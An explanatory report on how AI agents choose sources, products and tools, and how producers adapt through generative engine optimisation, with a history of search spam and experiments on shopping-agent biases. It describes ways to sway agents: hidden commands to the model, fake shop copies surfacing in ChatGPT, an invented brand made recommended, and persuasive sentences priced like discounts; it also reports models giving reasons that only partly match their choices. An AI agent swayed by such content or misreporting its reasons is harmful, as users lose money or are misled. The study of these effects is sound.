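# How AI agents' choice of sources and the content made to win it shape each other

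## How do AI agents choose sources, and why do producers adapt?

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model (LLM), that carries out tasks for a user by searching the web, reading pages, buying goods or operating other software. Most of these tasks require the agent to choose between options. For example, an agent that answers a question about back pain relies on a few websites out of thousands, and an agent that orders a stapler picks one brand. People who want the agent to pick their site or product study how it chooses and change what they publish. The companies that build agents notice some of these changes and adjust their systems in response.

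A *producer* is anyone who publishes content that an agent may choose, such as a newspaper, a shop, a developer of software tools or a propagandist. An agent's *selection policy* is the set of rules and learned habits by which it retrieves, ranks, trusts and uses one source, product or tool rather than another. In computer science, a "policy" is a rule that maps each situation to an action. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) uses the word in this sense for research agents, because they repeatedly decide what to search for and which document to inspect next.

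A model's learned habits can affect how often it searches the web more than its written instructions do. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave three OpenAI models the same 1,000 prompts, then swapped the models' instructions on when to search. o4-mini searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions and 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 under its own instructions and 169 under o4-mini's. Builders can edit the instructions quickly, but the habits come from training and nobody can read them directly.

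### One request, from query to purchase

Suppose a user types "find me a good pair of earbuds". The agent first decides whether to search. Agents given the same 1,000 prompts differed widely in how often they searched, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 searching for 825 of them. An agent that doesn't search recommends from memory, using patterns its model learned in training. An earbud maker can influence that memory only slowly, by getting people to write about its products on pages that later enter the training data.

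When an agent does search, it turns the request into its own queries. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*. For a user with a weedy lawn, the model might also look up "best herbicides for lawns". Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT sends about three queries per prompt on average. Some queries name brands that the user didn't mention. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan checked 27 ChatGPT conversations and found that the first search named such a brand in 21 of them. Brands in ChatGPT's own queries appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the search results. The sample is small, and the model may well have favoured those brands anyway, but the gap suggests that the choice of brands is partly settled before the agent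 loads any page.

A search engine then returns candidates. A producer can influence this stage by letting the engine's crawler (the program that collects pages) into its site and by using the same words as buyers. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test search system over 171,003 web pages, with a retriever that matches words. Pages fell in the ranking when a rewrite replaced "sleeping" with "somnolence". After retrieval, a slower model called a reranker scores each candidate against the query and reorders the list. Only the top of that list goes to the LLM. After rewriting, 5.8% of the tested pages dropped from tenth place to eleventh, which was below the cutoff, so they no longer appeared in the answer.

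Kim and colleagues write the whole pipeline as one formula:

A = G(q, F(q, R_k(q, D)))

The retriever R picks the k documents from the full set D that best match the query q, the reranker F puts them in order, and the generator G writes the answer A. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) describes how agents repeat the querying and searching until they have what they need. Amani and colleagues found that agents' later queries increasingly use terms from earlier results, so a page that an agent reads in the first round can influence what it searches for in the second.

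Finally, the agent answers or acts. In Amani and colleagues' data, ChatGPT received about 43 web addresses per prompt and cited about four. For a question about earbuds, it would also use product data. According to OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT considers prices and descriptions from sellers and other providers, other third-party content, and what the model would have answered before searching. It ranks the shops that stock a product by factors such as price and availability. A seller can therefore try to influence this last stage through its price and the product feed it sends to OpenAI.

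Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, expresses a page's chance of a citation as a product:

P(cited) = P(agent searches) × P(page retrieved, if it searches) × P(page cited, if retrieved)

If an agent searches on half of all earbud requests, retrieves a given page in a fifth of those searches and cites it one time in ten, the page is cited in 1% of answers. A single edit can raise the citation rate but lower the retrieval rate, which may leave the producer worse off. Martinez complains that most experiments start with the page already supplied to the model, so they measure only the citation rate.

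### What a producer earns

Three settings recur in the research: answers with citations, shopping, and the choice of software tools.

Where agents write answers with citations, the producer earns attention, which may mean a link, a visit, or only the repetition of its facts or its name. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, put the publisher's payoff as

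u_i = r_i − λ_i · d(x_i, x_i⁰)

Here r_i is publisher i's chance of being cited first, d is the distance between its current page (x_i) and its original page (x_i⁰), and λ_i is how heavily that drift counts against it. A rewrite benefits the publisher as long as the extra citations outweigh the drift. The formula leaves out the influence of pages that an agent uses but does not cite. On three platforms, Amani and colleagues traced between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers to pages that the agent had retrieved but not cited. The missing citations hurt a newspaper that depends on visits but may not matter to a propagandist.

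In shopping, a producer earns a sale when the agent chooses its product. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a mock online shop in which the agent sees eight products on one page and buys one, so the other seven earn nothing. Some stapler brands never sold, whichever of three models did the shopping.

A software tool here means an outside service that an agent calls over the internet, for instance to fetch a weather forecast. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the system retrieves a shortlist of tools and inserts their names and descriptions into the prompt, and the LLM picks one. Providers that charge per request earn money from every call, and they can write the text that determines the LLM's choice, which is often only a few lines long.

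### Signals, gaming and a disputed line

An AI agent can't try on earbuds, so it has to judge sound and comfort by *signals*, observable features such as a rating, a link from another site or a statistic, which its selection policy treats as evidence of quality. A maker can raise these signals through *improvement*, which means making the product better, for example by fitting a better battery that reviewers then praise. It can also pay strangers to praise the old battery, which is *gaming*, a change in the signal without a change in quality. The agent may see the same 4.7 stars in both cases, and OpenAI states on its help page that it does not verify reviews and ratings.

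Signals of quality become less reliable when producers game them. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If agents favour pages with many statistics because careful authors used to supply them, careless authors will add statistics too, and agents will no longer be able to use the count to identify careful work.

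*Search engine optimisation* (SEO), the practice of changing pages so that a search engine ranks them higher, has always included both improving pages and gaming the rankings. The same mix exists in *generative engine optimisation* (GEO), a newer practice of changing content so that AI systems that write answers retrieve, cite or recommend it. Neither practice is harmful in itself, and even gaming need not hurt the user, since a company that buys reviews may still make excellent earbuds. *Adversarial content* is a narrower term for content made to win an agent's choice in a way that works against the agent's user. Android Authority, citing The Guardian, describes copies of real online shops that surfaced in ChatGPT's shopping results. One imitated Russell & Bromley, a British retailer that had gone into administration in January 2026. Customers lost their money and exposed their card details.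 OpenAI describes its shopping research feature as avoiding low-quality or spammy sites, but a good copy of a respectable shop doesn't look like one of those sites.

No one defends fraud of that kind, but people disagree about where acceptable optimisation ends. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, point out that honest and dishonest optimisers both seek visibility in the answer and differ only in the constraints they accept. Both also work by editing text that the agent will read. Martinez therefore proposes four tests of the content itself: the facts and their qualifications must stay true; statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable; the page must inform its reader and contain no hidden commands to the model; and it must disclose its commercial intent and treat competitors fairly.

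Google's *Spam policies for Google web search* instead defines spam by purpose, as any technique "used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems". Under Google's guide for site owners, a site that writes a separate page for every likely fan-out query breaks the rules if it does so mainly to manipulate rankings or AI responses. A shop that adds a true, well-sourced statistic only because agents favour pages with statistics could pass all four of Martinez's tests, but a strict reading of Google's definition might still count it as spam. Martinez's tests are easier to apply, because purpose is hard to establish from a page, but a disclosure on the page may not reach the user. Wen and colleagues observe that accurate text that follows the rules can work as unlabelled advertising once an agent has included it in neutral-sounding advice.

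### What changes when a machine does the choosing

Producers courted human searchers long before agents existed, but a trick that sways some people fails on others, whereas millions of users of one agent share the same model and its habits. Those habits can change when the model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the new version spread its purchases in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop quite differently across the products, and it preferred the top row of the page instead of the bottom. Switching to another company's agent may change the choices less than users hope, since Blankenstein and colleagues found that five models from five companies tended to favour the same tools. Models agreed less in shopping, where Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time.

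Text now takes very little time or money to write and rewrite. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* reports that the researcher, Burke, paid $11.25 for a web domain and built a three-page site in about an hour. She added one launch post on the publishing platform Substack and used no fake reviews. A producer that can rewrite a page in minutes can try many versions and keep the one the agent picks.

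The user often never sees what the agent rejected. Someone who receives a single recommendation has nothing to compare it with, whereas someone scanning a page of search results can skip a suspicious link and try the next one. Wen and colleagues seem right to argue that citations don't solve this. Users can follow the links and check them, but the links lead only to sources the agent selected, so users still can't ask why a competitor is missing.

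### Moves and replies

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, helps explain why producers adapt. A *best response* is the action that gives a party the best result, given what the others are doing. Suppose two earbud makers split ten sales a day equally. Polishing a page for agents costs a maker the profit on one sale, and a maker who polishes alone gets eight of the ten sales. Polishing is the best response whether or not the rival polishes, since it nets the profit on four sales instead of two if the rival does, and seven instead of five if the rival doesn't. An *equilibrium* is a state in which no party gains by changing only its own action. In this example, both makers polish at equilibrium, and each still sells five pairs but earns one sale's profit less than if neither had polished.

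In a *leader-follower game*, or Stackelberg game, one party commits to a rule and the others respond to it. Here, the agent's builder leads and the producers follow. A builder can anticipate their response when choosing the rule. For example, if it expects sellers to pad their pages with statistics, it can give statistics little weight from the start. In practice, producers can't see the rule, so they try to infer it by testing. Wen and colleagues describe GEO firms such as Profound and AirOps, which repeatedly query live answer engines, log which pages get cited, and adjust their clients' content accordingly.

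In biology, *coevolution* means that two species each change in response to the other, as a parasite and its host do. Agents and producers coevolve if producers change their content because of the selection policy, the builder changes the policy because of what producers did, and producers then respond to the new policy. Changes with other causes do not count. For example, the Gemini update moved sales between products, but nothing in Allouah and colleagues' account suggests that Google made it in response to sellers.

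Much of the research lets only one side adapt. Allouah and colleagues had an AI seller rewrite a product description while the shopping agents stayed the same. Dekel and colleagues let publishers respond to one another over repeated rounds, on a platform whose mechanism stayed fixed. *AgenticGEO* (2026) uses the word "co-evolution" for a stock of rewriting strategies and a critic that scores them, both of which belong to the optimiser. Holding one side fixed is a sensible way to isolate an effect, but it cannot show where mutual adaptation leads. Martinez warns that even among producers alone, an experiment in which one producer adapts does not predict the outcome when all of them do.

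How builders respond is harder to observe. On 15 May 2026, Google (2026) announced its guide for site owners, with a section on GEO "misconceptions", in *A new resource for optimizing for generative AI in Google Search*. The same day, it clarified that its spam policies also cover AI-generated answers. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, noted that the clarification introduced no new rules. Google was plainly answering the GEO trade in public, but these documents do not show whether the ranking systems behind its AI answers also changed, or whether producers then did anything differently.

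## What did the fight against search spam teach?

Since the mid-1990s, search engines have faced content producers who adapt to them. Their history provides a long record of both sides changing, which research on AI agents mostly lacks. It is also directly relevant to agents that find their sources through search engines.

Search spam is roughly the part of SEO that games rankings. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines spam as anything done to raise a page's ranking without improving the page's true value. It separates boosting techniques, which raise the ranking, from hiding techniques, which conceal the boosting from visitors and the engine's staff. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010), a survey of about 250 publications, mentions an older test by Alan Perkins, under which a technique is not spam if a site owner would still use it "if search engines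 did not exist", or an engine has allowed it in writing. Such definitions are hard to apply. When researchers had several people label the same sites, agreement was 0.45 in one project and 0.56 in another, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Words and disguises

Early engines such as AltaVista and Lycos ranked pages mainly by the words in their text and address. A common formula multiplied a word's share of the page by its rarity across the collection. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words (0.2) and appears in 4 of 40 documents (a rarity of 10), so the page scores 2 for that word. The page's owner can double the score simply by replacing six other words with "apple", a practice called keyword stuffing. Some spammers pasted in whole dictionaries so that their pages would match rare queries that few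 legitimate pages matched. When engines began to filter out plain repetition, spammers scattered their keywords through copied news articles.

Search engines responded to spam by changing how much weight they gave each part of a page. The keywords meta tag, a field hidden from visitors where owners listed their page's topics, attracted so much spam that by 2005 engines gave it little weight or none. Google confirmed in 2009 that it ignored the tag in web ranking. The tag is a clear example of Goodhart's law. Ordinary text survived as a signal, partly because an engine can't find a page about back pain without looking at its words, and partly because a page stuffed with keywords puts off the visitors it attracts.

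Spammers who wanted both the ranking and the visitors had to hide the stuffing. They could use white text on a white background, or *cloaking*, in which a site's server sends one page to the engine's crawler and a different page to everyone else. The server recognises the crawler by its network address or by the name it gives when requesting a page. Perkins already listed cloaking in 2001. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina point out that some sites did this harmlessly, sending crawlers a copy without menus and advertisements, and that engines might even welcome it. They suggest that a crawler could identify itself as an ordinary browser, which defeats servers that check only the name.

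A technique similar to cloaking used scripts to redirect visitors to another page, which worked because crawlers of the time didn't run scripts. In 2006 Google temporarily removed BMW's German site for deceptive redirects of this kind. Castillo and Davison use the case to show that a high-quality site can also spam. Punishing the site was awkward because anyone searching for BMW presumably wanted to find it.

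### Ranking by links

The owner of a page controls its words but has less control over who links to it. Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues at Stanford built on this in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), which describes the method behind Google's early ranking. A page's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it:

r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and ω(q) is the number of links on q, so a page divides its influence equally among the pages it links to. N is the number of pages on the web. The formula models a surfer who follows a random link with probability α, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random. A page gets a high score if this surfer visits it often.

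Take a web of five pages. A library's page and a hobby forum link to each other, and a spammer owns a casino page and two filler pages. While the spammer's pages have no links, each gets only the random jump, 0.15/5 = 0.03, and the library and the forum get 0.20 each. The spammer then builds a *link farm*. Both filler pages link to the casino, and the casino links back to both. If t is the casino's score and f the score of each filler page, then

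t = 0.85 · 2f + 0.03 and f = 0.85 · t/2 + 0.03

which gives t ≈ 0.29 and f ≈ 0.15. The casino now outranks the library, although nobody else has linked to it. The extra score comes from the random jump. Every page receives a small share of jumps simply for existing, and the farm passes its shares to the casino and keeps them in circulation.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the general case. They proved that a farm lifts its target most when every filler page links to the target and to nothing else, and the target links only to filler pages. With k filler pages and no links from outside, the target's score is

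t = (αk + 1) / ((1 + α)N)

Each extra filler page adds about 0.46/N to the target's score, three times the minimum score, that of a page with no incoming links. A farm of 1,000 pages therefore gives its target about 3,000 times the minimum.

Spammers could gain more by cooperating. If the target pages of two equal link farms link to each other and stop linking back to their filler pages, both targets' scores rise by a factor of 1.85, because they no longer pass score to pages whose ranking doesn't matter. In larger groups, cooperating could hurt a member. When the targets of ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages link in a ring, the largest farm does worse than it would alone, so it does best to leave or charge the others for staying. If every target links to every other target, all ten farms gain, and the smallest gains most.

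Some spammers got links without building a farm, by posting them in blog comments and guest books, buying expired domains that other sites still linked to, or paying owners of popular sites. Others weren't trying to make money. During the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers around the world linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's home page until several engines returned it first for that phrase. To fight comment spam, Google proposed a "nofollow" label in 2005, which sites could attach to links so that engines wouldn't count them. The label removed the spammers' reward for posting links in comments, but it also made engines ignore labeled links that were honest recommendations.

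Link farms also had a weakness, because the most effective ones look alike. Program-generated pages often have exactly the same number of links, and search engines can look for that pattern. Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* objected that good link spammers no longer interconnected their pages at all. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had expected spammers to depart from the ideal design to avoid detection, even though their pages would score somewhat lower. Detection can therefore limit spam even when it misses most farms, because it pushes spammers toward less effective designs.

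### Trust from vetted pages

A farm lives on the random jump, so an engine can starve it by changing where the jump lands. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed that human experts vet a small set of seed pages and that the surfer jump only to those. In the formula, d(p) replaces 1/N:

t*(p) = α · Σ t*(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) · d(p)

Here t*(p) is page p's trust score, and d(p) is 1/S for each of the S vetted pages and 0 for every other page. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Trust passes along links and decreases at every step, because each page splits it among its links and the factor α reduces it.

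If an expert vets only the library in the five-page web, the library scores 0.54, the forum 0.46 and the whole farm 0. If the spammer then posts one comment on the forum linking to the casino, the forum divides its trust between the library and the casino.

| Page | PageRank before the farm | PageRank with the farm | TrustRank with the farm | TrustRank after one forum comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
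| Library (vetted) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Forum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Casino | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Each filler page | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.13 |

One comment puts the casino back on top because the farm has no links to the outside, so any trust that enters it keeps circulating among its own pages. Pages that anyone can write on are a real weakness, though this tiny web exaggerates the damage. A real forum has many thousands of links, and each carries little trust.

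The real test used AltaVista's index of August 2003, which the researchers grouped into 31 million sites. To find useful seeds, they ranked the sites by how much of the web each could reach through its links. The top of the list was full of spammers' copies of a well-known web directory, made either to raise the spammers' own scores or to attract links. The researchers dropped sites that no major directory listed, examined 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178, all run by an identifiable body such as a university, a government office or a company.

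To compare the two methods, Gyöngyi and colleagues sorted all sites by PageRank into 20 bands, each holding 5% of the total score, and judged a sample by hand. Nearly 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank band were spam, as were about half of those in the ninth and tenth. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five bands had almost no spam. The method helped much less further down. The top ten TrustRank bands were 86% good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and they left out 45% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links and so received no trust, however good they were.

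One of the three researchers judged the sites himself, which might have biased the result. A bigger limitation is that the test used a snapshot of the web from before the method was published, so no spammer had yet tried to get links from trusted sites to beat the method.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina later used the same idea to find farms. They calculated how much of its PageRank a site loses when the jump lands only on known good pages. Before the forum comment, the casino would lose all of it. The method flagged about 25,000 of the 31 million sites, and around 95% of the flagged sites were the targets of very large farms.

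### Content farms and Google's updates

By about 2010, search engines faced a problem that links couldn't solve. Companies known as content farms were paying writers small sums for thousands of articles on whatever people searched for. The articles were original and on topic but often nearly useless. In February 2011 Google released the Panda update, which lowered the ranking of sites with a lot of thin or copied material. Google said it noticeably changed the results for 11.8% of queries. The Penguin update of April 2012 targeted paid links, link schemes and keyword stuffing. At first it could demote an entire site, but in 2016 Google changed it to discount the spam links instead. This does less harm to sites caught by mistake, but a link buyer risks little more than the price of the link.

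Davison (2009) compared the contest to a game of chess in which the players can keep changing the rules. Few researchers have tracked it over time. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement, using searches for product reviews. The team built 7,392 queries of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They first did this in August 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from late October until September 2023, a period that included eleven substantial Google updates.

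Bevendorff and colleagues mainly measured affiliate links, which pay a page's owner a commission when a reader clicks through and buys. These links appeared on 29% of the pages from Startpage, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo, compared with 2.35% of a collection of 200 million popular web pages. The comparison is a little unfair, since few pages in the collection are reviews. When a simple research engine ranked the same collection by matching words, 18% of the pages it returned had affiliate links, though it also found fewer reviews. In the commercial engines' results, higher-ranked pages had steadily more affiliate links on average, and their text was more repetitive. Careful testers use affiliate links too, so a link doesn't make a review bad. The researchers therefore also sorted the most frequent sites by hand, and classed 4 of 45 as spam for Startpage, 14 of 62 for Bing and 19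 of 62 for DuckDuckGo.

Google's updates reduced search spam, but much of the effect wore off. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy Startpage results dropped after September 2022 and again, by less, after updates in February and April 2023. Between updates, affiliate pages slowly climbed back. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, and new ones appeared. Many of these spam sites had begun as plausible review sites and then switched to mass-produced lists of Amazon products.

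But the fading wasn't complete. By the end, Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, and on Bing the figure for the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Nobody outside Microsoft can say whether Bing acted against spam itself or benefited when Google's updates drove some spammers out of business. Over the same year, the vocabulary of the pages became more repetitive on every engine, which suggests the writing was getting worse even as link spam declined.

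News coverage of the study differed. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* led with the spam, while Search Engine Roundtable replied that the study found Google was improving. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* added that the improvement depended on constant updates. Search Engine Roundtable's reading is closer to the data. The study begins in 2022, so it can't show that Google used to be better, and it covers only one kind of query, which the researchers chose because sellers have so much to gain from it.

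They also found that the most common newcomers among the 30 most frequent sites were magazines, which suggested that a respected title could make good money from a separate section of weak product reviews. In March 2024 Google announced a policy against a related practice, *site reputation abuse*, in which an outside party publishes pages on an established site to borrow its ranking. Another policy banned *scaled content abuse*, the mass production of pages, by people or machines, mainly to manipulate rankings. A third covered spammers who buy expired domains to exploit their old reputation, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had described nineteen years earlier. In April 2024 Google said that its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 45%, but it did not release data that would let outsiders check the figure or see how long the improvement lasted.

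### How far the usual lessons hold

A ranking signal seems to hold up better as one of many than it does alone. The keywords tag lost its value, and people often conclude that any signal an engine rewards will do the same, but links lost only some of theirs. Even in 2003, about four in five of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank band were honest. Engines kept using links and added other evidence, including machine-learned combinations of many features and records of what users clicked. Castillo and Davison note that each addition gave spammers something new to fake, and some spammers posed as ordinary users and clicked. But spammers don't know which signals count, or how much, so they have to fake all of the likely ones.

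The broad order of events fits the belief that signals last longer when they are harder to fake, since keywords failed before links did. But a signal can become easier to fake over time. Large link farms were prohibitively expensive until the price of domain names and hosting fell, and by 2005 they were very common. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* describes attempts to base trust on scarce things such as domain registrations, and judges them only a partial answer.

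Whether a cost deters spammers also depends on what they earn. Castillo and Davison cite an estimate that spammers in 2005 could expect a few dollars for each sale through Amazon or eBay. Suppose that a sale pays $3 and one visitor in a thousand buys. A $10 domain then pays for itself after about 3,300 visits. That cost stops someone who needs a thousand domains to attract a few visitors, but not someone whose single page ranks first for a popular product. Fortune (2024) put the whole SEO business at $76 billion in 2023. With that much money involved, a signal has to be very expensive to fake before faking it becomes unprofitable.

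Reputation is the hardest signal to protect, because it takes a long time to build but can be bought quickly. Bevendorff and colleagues found that some of the spam sites they studied had probably been sold or hijacked, and a magazine that rents out a section of its site by the month is also selling its reputation. Being hard to earn protects a signal only if whoever earned it can't transfer it to someone else. The theory of strategic classification makes the role of this difficulty precise.

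However, search engines arguably stayed useful throughout. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated in 2005 that 10–15% of the web was spam, and other researchers found that 70% of the .biz pages they sampled were spam, yet people still came to depend on search engines. In Bevendorff and colleagues' data, more than half of the results were product reviews, which the searcher had asked for, and only one in eleven of the sites that appeared most often on Startpage was outright spam.

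Heavy use is weak evidence of quality, though, since searchers never see the better pages that spam pushed out. Castillo and Davison found that few studies measured whether the results people saw improved, while most measured how well a method detected spam. Keeping search useful also required staff to hunt for spam every year and new updates as the effects of earlier ones wore off. And it depended on searchers skipping the bad results, which an agent's user often can't do.

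## What do today's agents reward?

Producers put their effort into the signals they think agents reward, and much GEO advice is based on guesses about which signals those are. To find out what agents do reward, researchers show an agent the same options many times, change one feature at random, and count how often the agent's choice changes. Most of these tests leave out the search stage.

### Products

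In each trial in their mock shop, Allouah and colleagues shuffled the positions of the eight products, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and attached tags at random. One tag marked a product as sponsored, another as the shop's "overall pick", and a third as scarce. Because the tags were assigned at random, any difference in sales comes from the tag and not from the product. The detailed results cover almost 4,000 choices by each of three models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

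The researchers analysed the choices with a *conditional logit model*, which gives each product i a score:

v_i = β_position + β_tags + β_price · ln(price_i) + β_rating · rating_i + β_reviews · ln(reviews_i) + θ_i

The chance that the agent buys product i is then

P(i) = exp(v_i) / Σ exp(v_j)

where the sum runs over all eight products. Each β is a weight estimated from the choices, and θ_i covers everything else about the product, such as its brand. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a tag's weight gives the factor by which the tag multiplies the odds of a purchase. Claude Sonnet 4's weight for "overall pick" was 1.06, which gives a factor of 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being bought has odds of 1 to 9. The tag raises them to 2.9 to 9, a chance of 24%.

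The same calculation works for the other features:

| Change to a product bought 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Overall pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

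All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. They were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers choosing between brands. An extra tenth of a star doubled GPT-4.1's purchases, which looks excessive because a difference that small can easily be chance when a product has few reviews. The shop's own endorsement also had a large effect. With Claude, a seller with the endorsement tag could charge 92% more and sell just as often (e^(1.06/1.62) ≈ 1.92, where 1.06 is Claude's weight for the tag and 1.62 its weight for price). The "sponsored" tag reduced sales for products in the same position, but advertisers usually get a better position too, so the advertisement may still pay.

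The shop didn't sort its products by quality, so an agent could learn nothing about a product from its position. But Claude bought one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini, it offset an increase of about 17%. The researchers then replaced the web page with a plain text list, the kind of feed that a shop might offer to agents. Position still mattered, though Gemini now favoured the third place and the other two models the first.

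Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias. When the researchers also told them to prioritise price, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "overall pick" tag, but some of the position bias remained. A user can apparently change an agent's priorities more easily than stop it from reacting to the layout. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of eight otherwise identical products 16% of the time, according to MediaCat's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds*. Later models have improved on such simple tests.

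### How much position still matters

A later presentation of the mock-shop study, which names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, lists the same tendencies, including position effects that differ between models, but doesn't give effect sizes. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on people. The agents looked at more products than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect products further down the list, but position affected them less. They inspected products in the middle least.

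One possible cause is that models give more attention to the first and last items of a list than to those between, as Yi, Ling and colleagues found in *Attention Basin*. Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly when the model was set to low reasoning effort, which makes it think less before it answers. Higher effort reduced the penalty for middle products in every model that had one. Agents may be no more prone to this bias than their users. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most LLM agents showed little position bias when they chose from a randomly ordered list, and people showed more.

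The value of a good position also depends on how similar the options are. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered models two products with matching ratings and specifications. At equal prices, the models nearly always took the first one. But for the models that paid attention to price, raising the first product's price by 3.2% cancelled its advantage. The same kind of bias was worth a doubling of the price in the mock shop because the brands there differed, so price was only one consideration among several. Position therefore seems to work largely as a tie-breaker, which makes it valuable in markets where many products look alike.

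Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, had twelve models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, choose among five invented hotels with randomly assigned features. The top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of a recommendation by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. An environmental certificate added 11.6 points, and a large number of reviews added 8.3. Being listed first was worth about $12 a night on average, though for one model the advantage was about ten times the usual size.

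Research finds that rating and price also matter most to human travellers, but the models gave the environmental certificate more weight than people do. They ignored whether a hotel's management replied to reviews, which optimisation advisers recommend to hotels. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their reasons, the answers only partly matched their behaviour, so a hotel that asked an agent why it wasn't chosen would get a partly wrong answer. The models rarely mentioned list position or the number of reviews, though both affected their choices, and they cited brand far more than its tiny effect justified.

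### Sentences that work like discounts

Sellers have more control over their product descriptions than their ratings, so Buecheler and colleagues measured how much a single sentence in a description is worth. They added a sentence to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. They call this price increase the sentence's *price-equivalent*. Their reference model was GPT-4o, from 2024. They alternated the products' positions so that order would not favour either one.

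To the agent, the claim "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9% of the price of a pair of headphones. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8%, and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" only 1.3%. Several of these differences showed up only when prices varied. At equal prices, the agent chose the product with the 10,000-customer claim in every trial, but it also chose a product with a neutral factual sentence nearly every time. The neutral sentence's effect disappeared once the product cost about 2% more.

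Some sales tactics worked much better on the agent than others. It would pay only 1.6% more for a product labeled "Only a few left in stock", a standard sales technique. The recommendation by audio experts added almost nothing for a coffee machine, while a version naming a relevant kind of expert added 21.6%. Restating a percentage as a fraction had no effect, but the agent would pay 22.3% more when told "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than when told "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which is the same fact.

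These results come from pairs of products in a bare prompt, with only six pairs per category. An agent that reads outside reviews might check the claims or give them less weight. The percentages changed by several points when the researchers reworded the task, but the ranking of the customer claims is more reliable because it held under four wordings and in both product categories.

### Sources for answers

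Most of the evidence on agents that answer questions comes from comparing the sources they cite with Google's results. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) compared Google with four AI systems on 1,000 requests such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". It measured overlap as the number of websites that appeared in both Google's list and the AI system's, divided by the number that appeared in either, so two lists of ten that share two sites would score 2/18, or 11%. The average overlap with Google's top ten was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity Sonar Pro.

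Gemini's low figure is striking because Gemini uses Google Search to find its sources. The difference must therefore come partly from the queries it writes and the results it chooses to cite, not only from using a different search engine. A high Google ranking helps a page less than its owner might expect.

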